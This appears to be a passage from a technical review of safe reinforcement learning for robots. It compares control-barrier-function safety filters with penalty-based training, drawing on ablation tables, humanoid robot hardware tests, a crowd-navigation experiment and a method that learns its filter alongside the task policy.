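Yang and colleagues say that methods using only penalties train more slowly than theirs because the policy has to discover safe actions by itself. Their examples include a 2023 paper by Dunlap and colleagues on satellite docking with run-time assurance (an aerospace term for safety filtering), which they describe as using a fixed penalty, and the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues. But Krasowski and colleagues also filtered actions during training, so the contrast is overdrawn.

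### The CBF-RL ablations

For the ablations, Yang and colleagues trained a point-like agent to reach a goal in a two-dimensional world with randomly placed obstacles. They trained four variants, with both components, either one alone, or neither, and tested them in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Runtime filter | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | on | 99.0% |
| Filter and reward term | off | 92.7% |
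| Reward term only | off | 91.9% |
| Filter only | on | 98.8% |
| Filter only | off | 38.7% |
| Neither | off | 51.4% |

The reward term had the largest effect on whether a policy could run without the filter. Without the term, the success rate of the policy trained with the filter fell from 98.8% to 38.7% when the filter was removed, below that of a policy that had never had a filter. With the term, the success rate fell by only 6.3 points, but this still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The ablation therefore supports the claim that the policy can perform well without the filter, but contradicts any claim that it is guaranteed to be safe.

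The benefit of filtering during training to the final policy is less clear. When run without the filter, the policy trained with both filtering and the reward term beat the one trained with only the reward term by 0.8 points, less than the standard error of about 1.2. With random disturbances added to the motion, the gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%), or about three standard errors. The paper gives one success rate per variant, so differences between training runs could account for some of that gap. Filtering clearly helped during training by preventing violations and speeding up convergence.

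If the filter stays on, the reward term appears to add almost nothing, since policies trained with the term succeeded in 99.0% of the environments and those trained without it succeeded in 98.8%.

Yang and colleagues use a filter with a barrier rule for continuous time, but a simulator moves in discrete steps. For a point whose velocity the controller sets directly, they also prove that h can fall below zero by at most an amount that vanishes as the steps get shorter. The theorem applies to a controller that obeys the barrier rule in every state. The filter enforces that rule during training, but the theorem does not establish that the policy obeys it without the filter.

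### The hardware tests

The policies, trained in simulation, ran on a Unitree G1 robot without further training. On an obstacle course, a depth camera located obstacles, which the software modelled as cylinders. The robot steered around them even when its velocity command pointed straight at one. It then climbed stairs made of wooden pallets, with steps 14 cm high, using only measurements of its own joints and motion. Outdoors, it climbed concrete stairs of similar height.

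The hardest test used stairs with 30 cm steps. The robot climbed up and down them with the CBF-RL policy, but it caught its feet on the steps and stumbled with a policy trained without the CBF modifications.

These tests show that a policy can carry safer behavior from simulation to a real machine. They don't measure how reliable the policy is, because Yang and colleagues report no success rates or number of attempts for the hardware. The tests also don't show which component helped. The policy in the stair comparison was trained with both the filter and the reward term, and its reward also included a modified target for foot height and a penalty on foot force. If the policy it was compared with also lacked the modified target and the force penalty, part of the improvement may have come from them.

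### Kim's test with and without a filter

Kim argues that a penalty can make a policy "safety-informed" but not safe, because the policy can still trade safety for reward. A filter blocks unsafe actions regardless of reward, as long as its assumptions hold.

To illustrate this, Kim trained two policies with PPO to steer a robot through a moving crowd. One used an ordinary navigation reward, and the other added a barrier term inspired by CBF-RL. Kim then ran each policy with and without the same barrier filter, for 500 episodes per setting. With 20 moving obstacles, the results were:

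| Policy | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 80.6% | 89.2% |
| With barrier reward | 84.4% | 90.2% |

All the remaining episodes ended in collisions. The filter raised the base policy's success rate by 8.6 points, or almost four standard errors if we treat the episodes as independent. The barrier reward raised it by 3.8 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain that gain. With the filter on, the two policies' success rates were only a point apart.

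Kim's second policy is not a fair reproduction of CBF-RL, and Kim does not present it as one. Kim describes it as trained like the first policy but with the extra reward, and mentions no filtering during training. It therefore corresponds to Yang and colleagues' "reward term only" variant. Kim describes the extra reward as a penalty on barrier violations, but does not mention the bounded correction term or state the penalty's weight. That weight strongly affects how well a penalty works, so a better-tuned one might have helped more. In Yang and colleagues' task, the corresponding change raised success from 51.4% to 91.9%.

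In Kim's test, collisions still occurred in about 10% of filtered episodes. Kim attributes them to constraints that conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and to errors from modelling and discrete time steps. The study therefore compares an imperfect filter with a barrier reward of unknown strength.

Even so, in both studies, policies trained with a barrier reward failed more often without their filter. The failure rate rose from 9.8% to 15.6% in Kim's crowd experiment and from 1.0% to 7.3% in the CBF-RL navigation task, an increase of about six percentage points in each.

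Kim raises another objection that applies directly to the CBF-RL ablations, where the agent can change its velocity instantly and so can always avoid a stationary obstacle by stopping. In Kim's own simulations of such an agent, even a crude rule that only checks the next position prevented every collision in 100 trials. When the agent had momentum and limited acceleration, it collided in 87% to 93% of trials, even with a similar rule that looked two steps ahead. High success rates in the easy setting are therefore weak evidence about whether a policy can do without a filter on a machine that needs time to brake.

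### What the policy inherits from an imperfect filter

A policy that perfectly learns to follow the filter also learns the filter's mistakes.

One such mistake is needless caution. The earlier filter caps the cart at 0.8 m/s where 1 m/s would be safe, so a policy trained behind it with a correction penalty learns to propose 0.8 m/s. Turning the filter off afterwards doesn't recover the lost speed, because the policy still proposes 0.8 m/s. Switching to a more permissive filter doesn't recover it either without further training.

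Missed hazards are more dangerous. Suppose the filter assumes the cart can change speed instantly, and so allows it a speed in m/s of up to five times its distance from the wall in metres. But the cart can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Half a metre from the wall, the filter allows 2.5 m/s, although stopping from that speed takes 2.5²/(2 · 5) = 0.625 m. The correction is zero, so the penalty is zero. If the reward favours speed, training will push the policy towards this mistake.

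Kim's simulations show how much such a setting can matter. Kim ran 100 trials per setting, using an agent with momentum and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s². Barrier filters that allowed only a slow approach to obstacles prevented all collisions. The most permissive filters, with gains of 5 instead of 1 or 2, let the agent collide in 50% to 82% of trials. A correction penalty based on such a filter would have treated many approaches that ended in collisions as safe.

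A penalty for actual collisions can catch some of these cases in simulation, because it doesn't depend on the filter. The CBF-RL navigation reward includes such a penalty. But on a real machine, the machine would have to crash before the policy could learn from the penalty.

### When the filter is learned too

A learned filter can make both kinds of mistake, and the mistakes change as it learns. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a filter and a task policy together, starting with recorded data and a definition of failure. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three steps:

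1. It trains seven neural networks to predict how the system moves. Where their predictions disagree, the algorithm treats the model as uncertain.
2. It trains a filter in simulations with this model. The filter has to keep the system away from both failures and uncertain regions.
3. It trains the task policy behind the filter, using simulated and real experience, and adds the real data to the records for the next round.

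As the data grow, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter can allow more actions. The policy's reward is the task reward minus the unsquared size of the correction, with a weight of 1. Eisele and colleagues scale every action component to the range −1 to 1, so this weight doesn't depend on the original units.

Changing the filter during training could corrupt the penalty, because old records would contain corrections that the new filter would not make. Dyna-SAuR keeps the filter fixed while the policy trains, then starts the next round with a new policy and empty policy records, so each policy learns from only one filter's corrections. The model's data is kept between rounds. It contains no penalties, and it records the executed action because that action moved the system.

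Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker. It had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the methods they compared it with. On the cart, each of the ten runs had at most one failure. These counts leave out the initial data, which they collected without safety constraints and which included four million steps for the walker.

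The learned filters can be too restrictive, so their training objective includes a small penalty for restricting actions. When Eisele and colleagues removed that penalty, the walker's filters tended to become overly restrictive and the task return fell. Even with the penalty, the filter restricts actions more than necessary. In a check of five successive models for the cart, the model predicted well in a considerably larger region than the one in which the filter was allowed to operate.

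The correction penalty might make this caution last longer. A policy that learns to stay away from the filter's limits collects less data near them, so the model may remain uncertain there and the next filter may be just as strict. Eisele and colleagues report that the walker's return stagnated and that expanding the known region is difficult in high-dimensional systems. They did not train without the penalty, so the penalty's role is unknown.

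The filter can also miss hazards wherever the model is wrong but its networks agree. In the same check, every prediction inside the trusted region had an error below 0.01, but the check covered only two slices of a four-dimensional state space and tested only one-step predictions. The filter also has its own learning errors. Its training ends when simulated episodes stop getting longer, a practical rule that doesn't prove the filter is safe.

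Eisele and colleagues evaluate the policy together with its final filter, so their results don't show how the policy would perform without it. If someone removed the filter, the policy would keep the limits it learned in the last round, including any mistakes in them, and wouldn't benefit from later improvements to the filter.
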